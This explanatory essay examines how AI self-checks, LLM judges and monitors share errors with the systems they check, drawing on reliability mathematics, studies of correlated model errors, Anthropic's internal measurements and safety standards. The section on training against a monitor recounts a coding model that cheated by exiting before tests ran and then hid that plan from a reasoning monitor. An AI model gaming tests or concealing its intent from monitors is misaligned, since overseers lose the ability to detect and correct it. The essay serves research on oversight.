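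0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5 per cent

In 10,000 images, the recogniser makes 680 errors, and the check misses about 254 of them instead of 46. The table also shows two other cases with the same average failure rates.

| Relation between the recogniser and the check | Both fail | Share of the recogniser's errors that the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Different images are hard for each | 0.23% | 3% |
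| Failures are independent | 0.46% | 7% |
| The same images are hard for both | 2.5% | 37% |
| The check fails exactly when the recogniser does | 6.8% | 100% |

A tester who measured the check over all images would get the same figure, 6.8 per cent, in every case. To find out how useful the check is, the tester has to try it on images that the recogniser gets wrong. The best result in the table comes from a check that shares no hard images with the recogniser. A radar check on a camera system might come close to this in the dark, which hinders only the camera.

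The formula also assumes that, for a given input, chance alone decides whether each part fails. Two copies of one language model can break this assumption by giving the same wrong answer for the same reason, and can then do worse than the difficulty of the inputs would suggest.

### Evidence from programmers and language models

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a simplified missile-defence program from one specification, then ran each version on a million inputs. The versions were individually reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, far more than independence would predict.

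Language models may have more in common than the students did, since they learn from overlapping collections of text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found substantial agreement. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Two related models from Meta gave the same answer to 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8 per cent of theirs, although nobody had publicly stated a direct relationship between them.

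More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, so replacing a checker with a better model may not make it more independent. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys, because two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error if the key is wrong. Such mistakes are less likely to explain the results for a pair that gave the same answer, marked wrong, on about 22 per cent of all the questions.

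Shared errors also limit what developers can gain by asking several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

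At least one of the models was right on 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions. This is weak support for the study's inference that the group "knows" the answer, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer about 98.7 per cent of the time.

Agreement between models becomes more harmful when one acts on another's answer, because a second opinion from a similar model can reinforce a wrong answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model that receives a candidate answer and either adopts it or keeps its own. If the model is more willing to adopt wrong answers that it already leans towards, a source whose errors match those leanings will mislead it more often than an equally accurate source with random errors. For example, if the source is wrong on 20 per cent of questions, and the model accepts wrong answers it leans towards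 60 per cent of the time and implausible ones 10 per cent of the time, it will adopt errors on 12 per cent of questions when the source's errors match its leanings and 2 per cent when they are implausible.

The same applies to agents. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and conclude that engineers can't simply multiply the reliabilities of such components.

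A model that grades answers may also favour those that resemble its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often tell their own summaries from other texts, and that this ability was correlated with a preference for their own. More recent work found that language-model judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability.

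Not every model prefers its own work. When Gemini and GPT reviewed each other's code, Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own. But a reviewer without this preference can still miss errors it shares with the author, because if it doesn't recognize that a step is invalid, it will approve that step no matter who wrote the proof.

### Training a system on its own test

Using a measure in training can also make it less reliable. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are faulty and a monitor can detect 90 of them. The developers then train the model to avoid whatever the monitor flags. The detectable faults fall from 90 to 5, but some of the model's new behaviours happen to produce faults the monitor cannot detect, and these rise from 10 to 30. The monitor's detection rate has fallen from 90 per cent to about 14 per cent, or 5 of 35 faults.

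The improved model has 35 faults instead of 100. The monitor hasn't changed, but it now detects only 5 of the 35, or 14 per cent, and misses three times as many faults as before. Anyone who still relied on the original detection rate would badly underestimate the remaining risk.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) documents a case of this. A model being trained on programming tasks sometimes cheated, for example by making its program exit before the tests had run. Having a second language model read the first model's written reasoning was a good way to detect cheating, because the reasoning often stated the plan openly.

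Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so the model lost reward when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan in its written reasoning, so the monitor missed much of the cheating. This could happen without the model aiming to deceive the monitor, because training favoured attempts that passed the programming tests without triggering the monitor, and cheating with innocent-looking reasoning did both.

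*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar effect with human reviewers. It argues that if AI agents doing AI safety research are trained to satisfy reviewers, the mistakes that remain will mainly be those the reviewers are least likely to notice. The argument concerns tasks without clear standards of success, and it applies less to a coding task with thorough hidden tests.

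Training on a measure isn't always a mistake. The Brier reward for stated confidence improves calibration because the scoring uses the real outcome, which the model can't change by stating a different confidence. The risk is greater when the reward comes from another model's opinion, as it does for the proof writer whose grader has a second grader to check it. As a precaution, developers can keep a separate test out of training and use it only to measure the result. But that test gradually becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who trains ten versions and releases the one that scores best on it has selected partly for flaws the test doesn't detect.

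### What it takes to test the self-test

Since a self-test can share the system's errors, somebody has to measure how often it misses them. This takes more data than one might expect. If the self-test misses a share m of failures, the probability that it detects all of n independent failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, the tester needs enough failures that a self-test with a miss rate of 1 per cent would have at most a 5 per cent chance of detecting them all:

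0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 failures, and the self-test has to detect every one. If the plan allows one miss, the tester needs 473 failures to support the same claim, and if it allows two, 628. The plan has to be fixed in advance, because a tester who keeps adding failures until the result looks good enough can't claim 95 per cent confidence.

A good model fails rarely, so the tester may have to label a very large number of ordinary inputs to find enough failures.

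| Claim about the miss rate | Failures needed, all detected | Labelled inputs if the model fails on 2% | Labelled inputs if the model fails on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 1,450 | 29,000 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 14,950 | 299,000 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 | 2,995,000 |

If a model fails on 2 per cent of inputs and its self-test misses 1 per cent of those failures, errors go undetected on 0.02 per cent of inputs. Testing for undetected errors directly, without measuring the miss rate, would take about 14,980 labelled inputs, all without an undetected error, to support that figure. Establishing the miss rate would take almost the same number. Developers need labelled data to justify a built-in test, even if it can run without labels after delivery.

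Few experiments on self-assessment come near this standard. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 programming tasks, of which each model failed between 65 and 78. Even if a reviewer had caught every failure, the results would only have supported a claim that its miss rate was below about 4 per cent, and the actual reviewers were far from perfect.

The failures must also be independent, which can require even more testing. If a landing system makes 299 errors in successive images of one foggy approach, the tester has learned mostly about that approach. Testers can collect failures with less effort by causing them, as the NASA engineers did when they put black squares over parts of the camera image. But the miss rate then applies only to the kinds of failure that somebody thought to cause, which the monitor's designers are also most likely to have considered.

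An update to the model can make the result obsolete. Pan and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts whenever a model, prompt or tool changes. For systems that learn from their own experience, they suggest treating every lasting change as a new version that needs its own approval, and verifying important changes independently. If the self-test learns along with the system, its old miss rate may no longer apply either. A system that updated itself weekly could need hundreds of new failures each week to support the same claim.

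### A company that rates its work with its own models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses AI to evaluate AI on a much larger scale. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an R&D Automation Index that measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it can do most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

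By August 2026 Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and AL5 for none. Anthropic made these ratings with its own models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

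A judge that overrates work like its own would overstate Claude's share, though it could also understate the share if it missed some of what Claude had done. If the judge applied the same standard in both months, a stable bias would distort the figure of 26 per cent more than the rise since February, so the rise is easier to trust. Park (2026) writes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the post, that outside verification would require a common method and a check on the judge by a third party or by another company's model. Models from different companies often share errors, so a sample of human ratings would also be useful.

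Anthropic's monitoring figures don't show how much misbehaviour its monitor misses. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform, and every action passed through an automated monitor before it took effect. In a sample of more than a billion decisions from August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Well-behaved agents with a good monitor could produce the same figure as worse agents with a monitor that missed most of their misbehaviour. According to Park's summary, outsiders would need the monitor's detection rate for known misbehaviour, as well as tests by an independent red team, a group that tries to provoke failures.

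METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that one part of the evidence, a survey about the use of models, provided little information about overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* allowed for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, but kept these criticisms.

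METR later interviewed Anthropic's staff and had access to internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had unusually good access for an outside tester, but readers can check only part of its work. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted information. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own development.

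### Independent guards or self-checks

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue for relying as little as possible on an AI system's assessment of itself. Engineers are traditionally required to understand the behaviour of a critical component almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They propose instead to surround the AI with simpler systems that guard it, some of them conventional components that engineers can verify to a high standard. The runtime assurance of the NASA aircraft follows the same principle.

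This position fits the mathematics well. A conventional guard that calculates stopping distance from speed is not trained on the vision network's data, so there is little reason to expect it to fail on the same images. Engineers can also examine its code instead of inferring its miss rate from hundreds of failures.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards have a limit. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. They therefore see a continuum between trusting the AI and trusting only its guards, and recommend measures such as diverse components to reduce the trust placed in any learned part.

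The case for self-checking starts with the limits of outside testers. They aren't present when a deployed system meets an unusual input, and even if they are, they may be too slow to intervene. At Anthropic, human reviewers see about 50 high-priority cases a week. At that rate, they would review one case for every 4.5 million of the billion decisions in the August sample. An automatic check can examine all of them within seconds. If it has access to the network's activations, it may also detect uncertainty that never appears in the output. A simple guard would need a conventional specification, which nobody can write for many learned tasks.

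These are good reasons to put a check inside the system, but weaker reasons to have the same model supply it. A monitor built by a different team and trained on different data can run on the same computer, act just as quickly and, if the developer allows it, read the same activations. There is little evidence that a model has information about its errors that no outside observer could get, which would be the strongest argument for relying on its own judgment. Coding agents were overconfident about their work despite having direct access to it.

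The two kinds of check can also work together if the designer gives them different powers. A self-check could be allowed to stop the system or call a person, but never to switch off an independent guard. The guard then still works when the self-check misses an error, and fewer errors reach it because the self-check catches some. Pan and colleagues recommend something similar for agents, with restricted permissions and independent gates that the agent can't waive. However, every additional check can raise false alarms, and the arrangement fails if operators see a reassuring self-report and pay less attention to the guard.

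### Independence in safety standards

Safety standards require independence of both people and equipment, and generally require more of it as the possible harm increases. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and requires independence for 30 of them. For verification, independence means that someone other than an item's developer has to verify it. A tool can do the verification instead, but if it replaces a required check, the developer generally has to show that the tool is fit for that purpose.

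IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, applies the same idea to the people who assess the finished system. An independent person may be enough at the lowest of its four safety levels, but the highest requires an independent organisation. A company that grades its own model with another copy of that model would not meet this requirement, even if the grades were accurate.

US rules for nuclear power plants require engineers to separate the protection system from the control system. If a component shared by the two systems fails, the rest of the protection system must still meet all the requirements for that system. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, allows engineers to divide a demanding safety requirement between two elements, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. Engineers must look for single causes that could make both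 elements fail, such as the loss of a shared power supply or a software error present in both.

A separate monitor with its own sensor might pass such an analysis. A confidence figure from the model that gave the answer would be unlikely to pass, since the figure and the answer come from the same weights. Cases between these two are harder to judge, such as two networks that different teams trained on overlapping data. DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 grew out of conventional engineering and set no limit on how much training data two such networks may share. An assessor could ask for the rate at which both networks fail on the same input, which Eckhardt and Lee identified as important, and refuse to accept two separate accuracy figures in its place.
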